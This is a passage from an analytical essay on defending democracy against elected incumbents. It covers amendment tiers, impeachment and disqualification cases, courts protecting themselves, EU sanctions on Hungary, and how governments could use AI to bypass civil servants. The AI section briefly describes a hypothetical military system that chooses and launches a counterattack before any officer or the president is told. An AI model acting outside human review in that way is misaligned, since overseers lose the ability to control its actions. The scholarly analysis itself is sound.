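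Suteu reports that other scholars want courts to go further and judge the combined effect of many amendments instead of examining each one alone. That would suit executive aggrandizement, which proceeds step by step. But it still wouldn't cover anything a government does without an amendment, and it would expand the judges' veto.

Kenya's courts blocked the Building Bridges Initiative, a large package of constitutional changes that President Uhuru Kenyatta had promoted. Lower courts relied on a basic structure doctrine. In 2022 the Supreme Court rejected that doctrine but still stopped the package on the narrower ground that the constitution reserves the popular-initiative procedure for citizens and the president had used it himself. Because the ruling was about procedure, it leaves Kenya free to adopt the same changes in another way.

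### Tiered amendment rules

A constitution can also make its most important rules difficult to change without making them eternal. Rosalind Dixon, writing on the law blog Balkinization (2022), calls this tiered design. Changing provisions on a higher tier requires a more demanding procedure. Routine provisions remain easy to update, which reduces the temptation to replace the whole constitution or pressure judges.

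South Africa has such a system. Most amendments need two thirds of the National Assembly. Changing the constitution's founding values, which include regular elections and a multiparty system, requires 75 percent of the Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces. After the 2004 election the African National Congress held 279 of the 400 seats, enough to pass an ordinary amendment alone but 21 short of the 300 needed to change the founding values.

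A higher tier can also require a referendum, separate votes on separate subjects, or a delay. Dixon and Landau value separate votes because governments often hide a harmful change among attractive ones. In 2007 Venezuelan voters rejected a broad package from Hugo Chávez that would have abolished term limits, but two years later they accepted a proposal on term limits alone. Zimbabwe's voters rejected Mugabe's proposed constitution in 2000, and Bolivia's voters refused Evo Morales a fourth term in 2016. The following year, Bolivia's constitutional court ruled that Morales could run anyway. A referendum can stop a popular president, but like an eternity clause, it works only if the courts uphold it.

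Rogers and Bisarya favor rules that delay amendments, to stop "one-time majorities" from changing the rules of competition before voters can judge them under the old rules. In Sweden and the Netherlands, one parliament must approve an amendment and the next must approve it again after an election. Rogers and Bisarya also suggest letting the government either amend a core provision immediately, if a set share of opposition members agreed, or wait and pass the amendment again after the next election. The opposition could then delay a change but not block it forever.

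#### Failures that tiers might have prevented

Hungary is the most promising case for stricter amendment rules. In 2010 Fidesz and its ally won about 68 percent of the seats, slightly more than the two thirds they needed to change any part of the constitution. A 75 percent threshold for changes to the Constitutional Court's powers would have forced them to seek opposition votes. A rule requiring a second vote after the next election would have delayed the changes until 2014. But Fidesz won two thirds again that year under an electoral law it had passed itself, so delay alone might not have stopped the changes.

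The details matter because a dominant party will look for the weakest rule. Hungary required four fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution. But a two-thirds vote was enough to delete that requirement, and Fidesz did so in 2010. South Africa avoids this mistake by making its amendment rule subject to the constitution's highest threshold for amendment.

In India in 1975, a required delay might have kept parliament from amending the constitution within weeks while many opposition leaders were in jail. It would not have prevented the retroactive change to the election statute.

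#### Failures that tiers would not have prevented

El Salvador already had a two-stage rule, under which one Assembly had to approve an amendment and the next had to ratify it by a two-thirds majority. But the rule did not require an election after the first vote. Voters chose a new Assembly in February 2024. On April 29, two days before it took over, the outgoing Assembly approved a change that would let a single Assembly amend the constitution with three quarters of the votes. The new Assembly, where New Ideas held 54 of the 60 seats, ratified the change in January 2025. The party used the faster procedure that July to abolish term limits.

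Better drafting would have closed the gap but probably would not have changed the outcome. Bukele had been re-elected under a ruling from judges his party had installed, and a party with 90 percent of the seats can meet almost any voting threshold. Rules that reserve a role for the opposition are more promising in principle. Thailand's constitution, for example, requires 20 percent of opposition legislators to support an amendment, though in El Salvador that rule would have left the decision to one or two legislators.

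Honduras gave its presidential term limit the strictest possible tier of protection, but its judges removed the limit. Some scholars think a softer limit would have been safer. Rogers and Bisarya report a suggestion that presidents be allowed to return after sitting out a term, so that they have less reason to attack the limit. According to Marsteintredet, several earlier Honduran constitutions had such a rule, including those of 1924, 1936 and 1957. But a president who wanted to serve consecutive terms, as Hernández did, would still have had to remove it.

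Ecuador's tiered amendment rules failed in court but partly worked through public protest. Its 2008 constitution requires a referendum for changes to the state's "fundamental structure" and a constituent assembly for any restriction of rights. The Constitutional Court nevertheless let Rafael Correa use the easiest procedure, a vote in the legislature alone, to abolish presidential term limits. Large protests followed, and the legislature postponed the amendment's effect until after the 2017 election, so Correa had to leave office. His successor and former ally, Lenín Moreno, held a referendum in February 2018 in which voters restored the limit.

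In Paraguay in 2017, allies of President Horacio Cartes tried to allow his re-election by ordinary amendment, although the constitution required a constituent assembly. The Senate approved the proposal, but the lower house rejected it after mass protests and pressure from the United States and the Catholic Church, so no court had to rule. The stricter requirement apparently helped because the public could see that the government was using the wrong procedure. It is impossible to say how many people would have protested against re-election without that requirement.

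A determined government may also replace the constitution entirely. Chávez and Correa both did so soon after taking office. The Central African Republic's constitution had an unamendable presidential term limit. It also allowed no extension of the president's term, which became a problem when the pandemic threatened to delay an election past the end of that term. In 2022 the president of the Constitutional Court led a ruling against a plan to draft a new constitution, and the government removed her. The country adopted a new constitution without the term limit in 2023. Dixon and Landau cite a study by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in which constitutions of middling amendment difficulty tended to outlast both very rigid and very flexible ones.

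Tiered amendment rules could guard against some of the methods that Law and Justice used in Poland if constitutions covered more subjects. Rogers and Bisarya would write judges' retirement ages and terms, the boundaries of courts' jurisdiction and parts of electoral law into the constitution, so that a government could no longer change them with a simple majority. They warn against doing this for every subject, because voters may lose patience with a government that cannot carry out its program.

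Delay rules can apply to statutes too. In Sweden, ten members of parliament can force a twelve-month pause on bills that affect certain fundamental rights. Poland's Senate can delay a bill for up to thirty days. After the opposition won control of the Senate in 2019, it used this time to obtain opinions from the Venice Commission and mobilize public opposition, but the governing party, Law and Justice, had already remade the courts by then.

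## Replies that extend militant democracy to office-holders

Defenders of militant democracy can reply that the doctrine already covers incumbents, because impeachment, judicial review and rules that delay legislation all restrain a sitting government. Whether this reply works depends partly on what the doctrine includes, and scholars disagree about that.

### A dispute over definition

ICONnect's *Not Far Enough*, a contribution to a symposium on constitutional self-defense, defines militant democracy narrowly as pre-emptive legal instruments, most notably party bans, that confront anti-democratic opponents before they acquire power. This definition excludes measures against people already in government, so critics who accept it hardly need evidence from Turkey or Hungary to conclude that militant democracy cannot reach office-holders.

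At the other extreme, militant democracy could mean anything that makes a democracy harder to destroy, including independent courts, second chambers, auditors and a free press. The doctrine would then withstand the criticism, but only by absorbing checks that constitutional lawyers defended long before Loewenstein. His distinctive claim was that a democracy may violate its own principles in order to survive, and ordinary checks such as parliamentary questions can be justified without it. *Militant Democracy, Populism, Illiberalism* (Bourne and Rijpkema, 2022) traces how scholars have broadened this Cold War concept to deal with new kinds of party, and discusses the danger of stretching it too far.

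*Beautiful Spark of Democracy* (van Lit, 2025), a doctoral thesis on how democracies resist their own elected leaders, proposes calling a rule militant if it goes against one democratic norm to protect another. A party ban qualifies because it limits freedom of association, and an eternity clause because it limits what a majority may decide. The definition doesn't depend on who holds office, so it can include tools against incumbents, but it excludes checks that don't go against a democratic norm.

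In *Towards a theory of militant constitutionalism*, Manenschijn (2026) prefers a separate doctrine, which would cover the cases that militant democracy misses. She argues that party bans and open debate suit the fight against small parties, but constitutional decay often becomes visible only after a party has gained power. Militant constitutionalism has the modest aim of keeping government limited. She distinguishes the structures that limit government, such as an independent court, from the "militant" instruments that protect those structures, such as a clause that forbids abolishing the court.

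If Manenschijn is right, the critics are largely right about militant democracy, and the remedy lies outside it. A measure that restricts someone's political rights still needs a special justification that an ordinary check does not, whichever doctrine it belongs to. Three proposed extensions of militant democracy would apply to office-holders, and they differ considerably in how restrictive they are.

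### Removing or disqualifying the person

To ban a party, judges must infer the party's aims, whereas a case against a president or minister can rest on what that person did in office. The remedy in such a case is removal from office.

South Korea allows both party dissolution and impeachment. The Constitutional Court can dissolve a party, but only the government can apply, so this tool is useless against a president. In 2014 the Court dissolved a small left-wing party at the request of President Park Geun-hye's government. In 2017 it removed Park herself after she was impeached over a corruption scandal. Two thirds of the 300 members of the National Assembly must vote to impeach a president, and at least six of the nine constitutional judges must then agree to the removal.

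President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on December 3, 2024. A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and soldiers entered the Assembly building. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Within about three hours, 190 members had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to demand this, and Yoon lifted martial law before dawn. On December 14 the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85. The opposition held 192 seats, so at least twelve members of Yoon's party must have voted against him.

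The case then nearly failed because of empty seats on the Court. Three of the nine seats were vacant, so a single dissent among the six sitting judges could have kept Yoon in office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint the three judges whom the Assembly had chosen, so the Assembly impeached him too. His replacement, Choi Sang-mok, appointed two of the three. On April 4, 2025, all eight judges voted to remove Yoon. Two of those judges' terms ended two weeks later.

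Korea's institutions worked well, but they faced an open break with constitutional rule. Yoon's martial law resembled Fujimori's self-coup in Peru more than executive aggrandizement. The judges had to assess the events of one night, much of which the country had watched live. When a government weakens its courts and regulators over several years, judges have no comparable single event to assess.

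An earlier Korean case suggests how the Court might treat smaller offenses. In 2004 the Assembly impeached President Roh Moo-hyun, partly because he had publicly favored one party before an election. The Court found that Roh had broken the law but kept him in office because it reserves removal for grave violations. If judges apply that standard to each act separately, an incumbent who never commits a grave violation is safe from removal. They could instead weigh the acts together, as German judges would in a ban case, but they would then be removing an elected president over a pattern that the president's supporters would deny.

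Impeachment also depends on members of the incumbent's own party. In February 2021, 57 of 100 American senators voted to convict Donald Trump over the attack on the Capitol, ten fewer than the constitution requires. A conviction would have allowed the Senate to bar him from future office by a simple majority.

Some statistical evidence supports having such a procedure. *Topografie van de weerbare rechtsstaat* (Manenschijn, Rijpkema and Bruintjes, 2024), a review of research on constitutional safeguards written for the Dutch interior ministry, cites a study that used a database of 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. The study found that governments comply with the constitution significantly more where it allows the dismissal of a leader who violates it. An oath of office had no such effect, perhaps because politicians face no penalty for breaking one. But this is a single study, and causation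 could run the other way, since politicians who intend to obey a constitution have less reason to resist a dismissal clause.

#### Brazil and Bolsonaro

Removal ends a term in office, while disqualification stops a person from seeking another. Brazil disqualified Jair Bolsonaro only after voters had voted him out. While he was president, his opponents filed more than 140 requests for impeachment. The speaker of the lower house decides whether such requests go forward, and none of them did.

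In July 2022 Bolsonaro summoned foreign ambassadors to his official residence and attacked the reliability of Brazil's voting system in a speech broadcast on state television. He narrowly lost the October election and left office at the end of the year. In June 2023 the Superior Electoral Court ruled by five votes to two that he had abused his power, and barred him from elected office until 2030. In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Federal Court convicted him, by four votes to one, of attempting a coup to stay in power after his defeat, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison.

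Both rulings came after Bolsonaro had lost office and become a challenger again. Disqualifying him therefore worked much like a party ban, but the judges had better evidence because they could examine how he had used power. This partly solves Capoccia's paradox, because a former incumbent has a record and no longer controls the government. Leaders who lose office can return, as Trump did, so the power to disqualify them is valuable, but it comes too late to limit what they do in their first term.

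The ban on Bolsonaro did not cover his movement, and in December 2025 he named his son Flávio as his candidate for the 2026 presidential election, much as Thaksin's relatives had taken his place in Thailand. A new incumbent also stands to gain from a rival's disqualification. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva appointed two of the seven electoral judges about a month before the 2023 ruling, and both voted against Bolsonaro. Alexandre de Moraes was in charge of the criminal case, although prosecutors said the plotters had planned to kill him. These ties do not make the verdicts wrong, and former commanders of the army and air force testified that Bolsonaro had discussed with them ways of overturning the election result. But judges with fewer ties to the case would have been harder to accuse of serving Lula.

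Governments can misuse disqualification more easily than a party ban, because disqualification removes the one rival who might win and leaves enough of the opposition on the ballot for the election to look competitive. Venezuela's comptroller general, an official in charge of auditing, barred the opposition leader María Corina Machado from office for fifteen years. The country's highest court upheld the disqualification in January 2024, six months before a presidential election.

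A court removed Yoon for a grave breach of the constitution that he had already committed, so justifying his removal hardly requires a theory of militant democracy. Barring Bolsonaro comes closer to meeting van Lit's test because it restricted his right to stand for office, and the choice of voters who wanted him, to protect later elections.

### Courts that defend themselves

Removing or disqualifying an incumbent requires judges whom the incumbent does not control. In 2024 two constitutional lawyers proposed that courts protect their own independence. They accept that militant democracy's traditional tools are inadequate against gradual decay and want to add a new one. They argue that a constitutional court has a duty, not just a right, to strike down any reform of the court's design that serves a process of democratic decay.

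The proposal covers attacks on the court's independence, such as a new procedure that lets the government choose the judges, and attacks on its power to review government actions. A legislature may still take ordinary policy choices away from judges, as long as the courts can protect elections and the checks on government. If the reform is a statute, the court can review it under the constitution. If it is a constitutional amendment, the court would also have to hold that some amendments are unconstitutional, as courts in India and Colombia have done.

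The word "serves" is difficult to apply because it could refer to what the reformers want or to what the reform is likely to do. If both point toward decay, judges should strike the reform down. If neither does, they should leave it alone unless it is unconstitutional for some other reason. But intent and effect can differ, as when a clumsy autocrat proposes a reform that will achieve little, or a well-meaning government makes it easier for its successor to capture the court. The lawyers leave such cases to the judges and admit that these cases will arise often, because aggrandizing governments hide their aims. The tool therefore gives the most certain answers about blatant attacks, although the lawyers want it to deal with gradual ones.

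#### Israel and Poland

Israel's Supreme Court had to rule on a reform of its own powers. In January 2023 Justice Minister Yariv Levin announced a plan to give the governing coalition control of the committee that selects judges. Appointing a Supreme Court judge required seven of the committee's nine votes, so no branch could decide alone. Mass protests led the government to pause the committee bill. In July parliament passed another part of the plan, an amendment to one of the Basic Laws that serve as Israel's constitution. The amendment stopped courts from reviewing whether decisions by the government and its ministers were reasonable.

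On January 1, 2024, the Supreme Court struck down the amendment by eight votes to seven, in the first case that all 15 judges had heard together. The lawyers who made the proposal find this a harder case than the selection committee, because limiting reasonableness review can look like an elected government pursuing its own policies, which their theory normally allows. They think the Court was justified because the amendment was part of a larger package and because the government could have used its new freedom to replace independent legal advisers.

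The ruling also depended on timing. Two of the eight judges in the majority had retired in October, and Israeli law gave them three months to finish pending cases. If the judgment had come a few weeks later, the amendment would have survived. In March 2025 parliament changed the selection committee after all, through a milder law due to take effect after the next election.

Israel's government did not defy the 2024 judgment, but Poland's had defied a similar one. In December 2015 the Law and Justice majority passed a statute that required the Constitutional Tribunal to hear most cases with at least 13 of its 15 judges and to decide them by a two-thirds majority. Only 12 judges were then sitting, because the Tribunal and the government disagreed about who held the other seats. In March 2016 those 12 judges reviewed the statute without following its rules and held it unconstitutional. The government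 dismissed their judgment as an opinion and refused to publish it. The Tribunal president's term ended later that year, and a judge chosen by the governing party replaced him.

The proposal's defenders foresee such standoffs and answer that an open constitutional crisis is often better than losing constitutional government quietly. They add that a court can slow a government even when it cannot stop it. The Polish ruling made the breach visible to other European governments and to Polish voters, but it did not save the Tribunal.

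Public support could make defiance riskier, but judges find it particularly hard to win. In survey experiments in the Netherlands, Germany and France, van Lit found that an appealing justification from the government could outweigh a judge's warning about an undemocratic measure. People were also less inclined to support a warning if they thought the person giving it was self-interested, and judges are open to that suspicion when they strike down limits on their own court's power.

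Self-defense also works only when there is a reform for the court to strike down. A government can capture a court without one by waiting for vacancies and filling them under the existing rules, or by replacing the judges, as El Salvador's Assembly did. Its appointees could then invoke self-defense against a later reform meant to restore the court's independence. The lawyers' test would not support them, since such a reform doesn't contribute to decay, but the appointees would apply the test themselves.

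#### Germany's amendment of December 2024

Germany tried to protect its Constitutional Court in advance. On December 19, 2024, the Bundestag approved an amendment to the Basic Law by 600 votes to 69, and the Bundesrat agreed the next day. The amendment secures the Court's status as an independent constitutional body, its two Senates of eight judges, the judges' single twelve-year term and their retirement age of 68. It also guarantees that the Court's decisions are binding and keeps judges in office until their successors take over. A government with a simple majority can no longer add a third Senate and fill it with loyalists, or lower the retirement age to create vacancies.

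But the rule that each chamber elects judges by a two-thirds majority remains in an ordinary statute, as does the requirement of six votes for a party ban. A simple majority in the Bundestag could change the election rule and then choose half of the Court's judges without the opposition. The Bundesrat could object to the change but not veto it.

There was a reason to leave the election rule flexible. The two-thirds requirement lets any party with more than a third of the seats block every candidate, and if the rule were in the Basic Law, a simple majority could not change it to end the blockage. The concern is realistic, since the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens together won 413 of the Bundestag's 630 seats at the 2025 election, seven short of two thirds. The amendment partly addresses the problem by allowing a law that lets one chamber fill a vacancy if the other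 fails to do so in time.

The Basic Law requires each chamber to elect half of the Court's judges but does not specify the majority needed, so a future government could abolish the two-thirds rule by statute. The Court could then have to apply the 2024 proposal. The judges would have to decide whether the change was a legitimate alternative or an attempt to capture the Court, and they would be ruling on how their own successors are elected.

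### Enforcement by the European Union

Judges and officials outside the country are harder for a national government to capture. The European Union can act against a member state in several ways, and it used most of them against Hungary under Viktor Orbán.

Article 7 of the EU's founding treaty is the most political of these. Four fifths of the member governments can declare a clear risk that a country will seriously breach the Union's values, but the declaration has no direct legal effect. Before the country's voting rights can be suspended, the leaders of all the other member states must agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in September 2018 by 448 votes to 197. The member governments held hearings for years without even voting on whether there was a clear risk. The unanimity rule also lets two aggrandizing governments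 protect each other. Hungary and Poland, which faced its own Article 7 case until 2024, had each promised to veto sanctions against the other.

The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes been more effective. In 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age of its Supreme Court judges to try to force out more than a third of them. The Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law, and by the end of the year parliament had reinstated the judges. The order worked partly because the Court could name the specific law and judges. It has no similar remedy for a hostile takeover of newspapers by the government's allies.

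#### Withholding money from Hungary

Since 2021 the EU has also been able to suspend payments when breaches of the rule of law put its budget at risk. A qualified majority of member governments can approve a suspension, so a single ally of the targeted government cannot block it. In December 2022 the member governments suspended about €6.3 billion meant for Hungary. The European Commission, the EU's executive, used other funding rules to hold back much larger sums.

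Hungary responded by passing a judicial reform in May 2023 that strengthened a council of judges against political influence. On December 12, 2023, its parliament created a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate organizations that receive foreign money. The next day, the Commission made about €10.2 billion available to Hungary, a day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the decision. Withholding funds had led to a reform of the courts, but the government found another way to put pressure on its critics.

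The legal test explains part of this result. Under the 2021 rules, the EU may suspend money only if a breach affects its budget, or seriously risks doing so, in a sufficiently direct way. Corrupt public contracts and courts that fail to punish fraud meet that test. An unfair electoral system or a captured broadcaster usually does not, even though each may do more to keep a government in office.

In April 2026 Hungarians voted Orbán out after sixteen years. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won more than two thirds of the seats under an electoral system that Fidesz had designed to reward the largest party. It is hard to say how much the EU contributed to Orbán's defeat. Hungary still could not access some €18 billion in EU funds in 2025, the economy had barely grown for three years, and Magyar promised to get the money released. But Orbán had received EU funds with few interruptions during his first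 twelve years in office, and that money had helped him stay there. Inflation, which passed 25 percent in early 2023, would have hurt any government.

The new government inherited a president, a chief prosecutor and a Constitutional Court that Fidesz had chosen, several of them for terms running well beyond the election. With two thirds of the seats, Tisza could amend the constitution alone, as Fidesz did after 2010. It needs much of that power to undo what Fidesz entrenched, but no rule limits it to that purpose. EU funding gives Brussels some influence over these reforms, though probably less than it would have over a government with few allies.

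#### Whose democracy the EU would defend

Some scholars describe these measures as militant democracy at the European level. According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, a survey of the debate, the political theorist Tom Theuns thinks the argument for militant measures is strongest when the threat endangers the polity's existence as a democracy and the measures are necessary. For lesser threats, a democracy should use ordinary penalties, such as fines, without restricting its opponents' political rights.

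The justification for suspending a member state's vote depends on which polity is under threat. Orbán's government endangered democracy in Hungary more than in the Union. If the EU suspends Hungary's vote to protect Hungarians from their own government, it reduces their representation in Brussels in order to protect it at home. If the purpose is to protect people in other member states, the EU needs evidence that democratic decline in one country damages decisions that bind them all. There is some evidence of this, since a government that keeps power unfairly still helps to make European law.

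In *Thinking EU militant democracy beyond the challenge of backsliding member states*, Feisel argues that the existing literature is too preoccupied with backsliding governments. Scholars started from an urgent problem and borrowed a concept that seemed to fit it. Feisel proposes first working out what defines militant democracy and whether it can be applied to the EU at all, so that scholars of militant democracy and scholars of the EU can learn from each other.

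For the EU's own democracy, the closest equivalent of a party ban is a rule that lets an EU authority remove a European political party from its register for seriously breaching the Union's values. The party then loses its European legal status and its EU funding. Like a national ban, deregistration targets an organization. It would not remove any minister from a national government, so the EU gains less against incumbents as it copies militant democracy more closely.

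Another objection is to applying the doctrine beyond the state at all. A German court that bans a party takes an option away from citizens, but it does so under a constitution that they can regard as their own and that also protects them from one another. When the EU punishes a government, officials and leaders whom that country's voters did not elect override a choice those voters made. Orbán campaigned for years against interference from Brussels. The usual reply is that Hungary joined voluntarily, accepted the Union's values in the treaty and could leave. This is a good answer for fines and funding conditions, which resemble the terms of a contract, but a weaker one for suspending a country's vote, because its citizens would remain bound by laws their government had no part in making.

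### What has stopped incumbents

Removal, self-defending courts and outside pressure each seem to work only under favorable conditions. *Democracy in Trouble*, by Williamson, Akor and Edgell, examines what has stopped aggrandizing leaders in practice. It uses V-Dem data to identify five democracies that survived an attack by their own elected executive, and matches each with a similar case in which democracy broke down, making nine cases in all. One pair is South Korea and Hungary. Both had been democratic for more than 15 years when their leaders began to undermine democracy, and they scored 0.84 and 0.86 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy. South Korea's democracy declined under President Lee Myung-bak, who took office in 2008, but later recovered, while V-Dem counts Hungary's as having broken down in 2018.

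Leaders used similar methods in the democracies that survived and those that broke down, often targeting the news media, civil society and the courts. The surviving democracies differed in that their leaders made serious mistakes. Corruption and economic mismanagement led to protests, and the leaders responded badly, overestimated their popularity and lost office through elections or impeachment. Where democracy broke down, leaders avoided such crises or escaped blame for them, often by turning people against a common enemy.

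Yoon's martial law fits this explanation well, and Orbán's defeat fits it to some extent. In February 2024 Hungary's president resigned after pardoning a man who had helped to cover up child abuse, and the scandal led Magyar to break with Fidesz. But the study counts Hungary among the failures, and Laebens also listed it as an incumbent takeover. Neither classification was necessarily wrong, because an incumbent can lose an unfair election. Hungary's case shows that takeovers are less final than the word suggests. It also shows a problem with explaining survival by leaders' mistakes, since any leader who loses power will seem in hindsight to have made some. Williamson and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and warn that nine cases may not be representative.

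van Lit tested institutions on a larger scale. He started with every democracy since 1990 whose elected government had led a decline, and looked at its institutions in the years before the decline began. For each he searched for a country in the same region that had been similar in all the chosen respects except one and had not declined. If strong courts prevent decline, for example, the countries that escaped should have had stronger courts than their counterparts. Van Lit ran 21 such comparisons, covering courts, legislatures, civil society, polarization and public support for democracy. He concludes that no single institutional arrangement makes a democracy resilient.

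This is evidence against relying on any one of the extensions, but it does not test them directly. Van Lit's measures include how independent the highest court is and how well the government obeys it, but not whether the constitution contains an eternity clause or a bar on former presidents. He also studies what prevents a decline from starting, whereas removal and outside pressure are meant to stop one already under way. The dates can also be awkward, as V-Dem puts the start of Hungary's decline in 2006, four years before Orbán returned to power. Van Lit therefore compared Hungary in 2005 with its closest match, Albania.

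The rest of his thesis is about people rather than institutions. Dutch civil servants told him they had several times persuaded ministers to drop proposals that would have harmed democracy, without going outside their departments. Ministers who do not realize that a proposal would harm democracy are presumably the easiest to persuade. Van Lit studied when people defend democracy more than whether they succeed, and he cautions that his interviews come from a country where democracy is comparatively secure.

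Research on courts is similarly mixed. *Dr. O’Donohue* (2026) is a European Center for Populism Studies (ECPS) interview with Andrew O'Donohue, a Princeton political scientist who has compared the United States, Turkey, Israel and Brazil. He warns that courts can enable democratic decay and questions common assumptions about judicial independence. He places more hope in opposition mobilization, institutional reform and coalitions that will defend constitutional limits. Four countries are too few to show how often courts help or harm democracy, but they include examples of both. Brazil's judges acted against Bolsonaro, while Turkey's courts have put growing pressure on the opposition.

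The review by Manenschijn and colleagues covers far more countries, though less directly. They searched for quantitative, peer-reviewed studies of safeguards written into constitutions. Manenschijn says the team narrowed about 900 search results to roughly 30 studies, then added others from reference lists and their own knowledge. The final 49 studies provided some evidence on 18 of the 26 safeguards they considered.

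The evidence is limited for the safeguards closest to militant democracy. Only one study, using data from 157 countries between 1950 and 2015, had tested eternity clauses. It linked them to a lower risk of declining compliance with the constitution, but only in wealthy countries. Several studies found little or no connection between judicial review and how long a constitution lasts. One found that countries with judicial review scored lower on the rule of law, although this may be because countries with weak legal systems are more likely to adopt it. Constitutional rights had more effect where courts were independent and where the rights protected organized groups, such as trade unions, that could fight for them.

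These studies also measure different outcomes. Many measure whether a constitution survived, but a government expanding its power can keep a constitution in place while making it meaningless, and a new constitution can be an improvement. The review largely excludes party bans, partly because the Dutch ban is in the civil code. In one study, however, constitutions that guaranteed a right to form parties were associated with a higher risk that leaders would violate the constitution, perhaps because such a right makes bans harder. Another study linked the same right to freer elections.

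The review's most encouraging results concern strong parliaments and the sharing of power between institutions. In data from 150 countries, those whose legislatures had more power to question and investigate the executive tended to have less corruption and a firmer rule of law. Another study linked strong parliaments to fairer elections. The Dutch team thinks such arrangements deserve more attention than they usually get in debates about eternity clauses and judicial review. But formal powers help only if legislators use them. The American Congress kept its powers in 2025, but its majority largely stopped investigating the president. In Korea, votes from a dozen members of the president's own party were enough to impeach him.

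## Delegating and automating government work with AI

Even a government with a loyal majority and a friendly court needs officials to carry out its decisions. The official who has to open the file, stop the payment or sign the deportation order can refuse, delay, tell a journalist or decide the case is not worth pursuing. The Dutch civil servants van Lit interviewed had talked ministers out of harmful proposals, and Huber expects German officials to uphold the constitution even against the leadership of the state.

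AI could weaken these checks through delegation and automation. Delegation means giving an AI system or its supplier a decision that officials used to make. Automation means carrying out decisions by machine, without an official who could refuse, delay or report them. A tax office can do one without the other, for example by letting software choose whom to audit but still sending a human auditor, or by having software freeze bank accounts that an official has chosen. A government can often do both under its existing powers to organize its own offices, so it may not need a new statute or constitutional amendment.

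Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, compare the civil service to ballast, because the number of officials and their long careers slow any change a new president orders. Changing an AI system's instructions is much easier than replacing tens of thousands of people. Schneier and Sanders imagine a single new prompt making an automated welfare program favor one group over another.

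### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes five mechanisms by which AI could concentrate power in the American presidency. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argues that all five fit existing constitutional doctrine and require technology that is at most a few years away.

AI could help a president consolidate power by prolonging emergencies. American courts tend to defer to presidents in an emergency, so the main limit on emergency powers has been that emergencies end. If hostile states can use AI to attack power grids and banks constantly, a president could treat the emergency as permanent and leave the surveillance systems running. But the United States already had more than 40 national emergencies in force when Rozenshtein spoke, so AI would add to an existing problem.

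Another mechanism is propaganda. The First Amendment does not limit the government's own speech, and AI makes it easy to send every citizen a different message. A third is secrecy in national security, where classified programs would rely on AI systems that even their designers cannot fully explain. Rozenshtein imagines a military system that detects an intrusion, chooses a counterattack and disables foreign networks within three minutes. An officer learns of the counterattack afterward, and the president is told in the morning.

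Complete enforcement of the law and AI that applies the president's preferences, the two remaining mechanisms, have more to do with ordinary officials.

#### Enforcement without discretion

American law contains thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, far more than agencies could enforce in full. Prosecutors therefore choose cases, and inspectors overlook minor violations. In *Heckler v. Chaney* and other cases, the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule, because agencies have to ration their resources. Rozenshtein points out that Congress could also set harsh penalties because it expected officials to reserve them for serious cases.

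AI could remove the need to ration enforcement. If officials pursue one violation in fifty and the fine is $1,000, a violation costs the offender $20 on average. If software detects every violation and issues every fine, the average rises to $1,000 without any change in the law. Rozenshtein gives the example of a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action against each person for immigration officers to carry out.

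A president could defend such a system by citing the constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", since full enforcement is arguably the most faithful kind. Software might also treat people more consistently than thousands of officials with different habits and prejudices.

But an incumbent who wants to stay in power has little use for fining everybody, including the government's own supporters. Detecting every violation and punishing people selectively would be more useful. Once software has found every violation, lack of staff no longer explains why the government pursues one person and ignores another. In India, some organizations that lost their licenses to receive foreign money really had failed to file accounts. A thorough automated audit would probably find a similar lapse in almost any organization, so a government could have a genuine violation ready to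 use against each of its critics.

#### The president's preferences in every office

Harry Truman predicted that his successor Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen". Under unitary executive theory, the Constitution gives the president control over the whole executive branch. Rozenshtein argues that the main obstacle to this control has always been practical, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees.

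He describes how AI could remove this obstacle. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would then have to check their memos and decisions with the model before acting. Presidents have time to form views on perhaps 20 or 30 issues, but the model could supply a presidential view on wetland permits or the labeling of organic food. White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of the model's answers and correct the model where they had drifted from the president's views.

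Rozenshtein cites the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team the Trump administration set up in 2025, as evidence that this has begun. He says it used Llama 2, a freely available AI model from Meta, to sort federal employees' replies to an email about downsizing and resignation. But in a later interview he said he knew only what the press had reported and did not know how far DOGE had got.

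The interviewer, Jack Goldsmith, a law professor and former senior Justice Department official, doubts in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a model could reliably reproduce a president's wishes. He gave the example of a second American strike on an alleged drug boat near Venezuela in September 2025. President Trump later said that he would not have wanted it, and Goldsmith asked why a model would have predicted this better than the officials involved. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. He thinks a model would add least in prominent cases like this one, where aides already work hard to please the president, and most in routine decisions that no political appointee sees. He also stressed that the model only has to be better than human subordinates at doing what the president wants.

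Goldsmith also strongly doubted that the US government was competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein replied that it would be easiest in adjudication, meaning decisions on individual applications and claims, which he estimates makes up 99 percent of the executive branch's work by volume. An agency could have one model score every asylum application, and the White House could then raise or lower the score an applicant needs, without the cooperation from hundreds of asylum officers that such a change previously required. This is the most convincing part of his account because it doesn't require a model of the president's mind.

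### What disappears with the officials

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) name four risks of replacing officials with AI agents. They concede that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works, and they don't think the government should do without AI.

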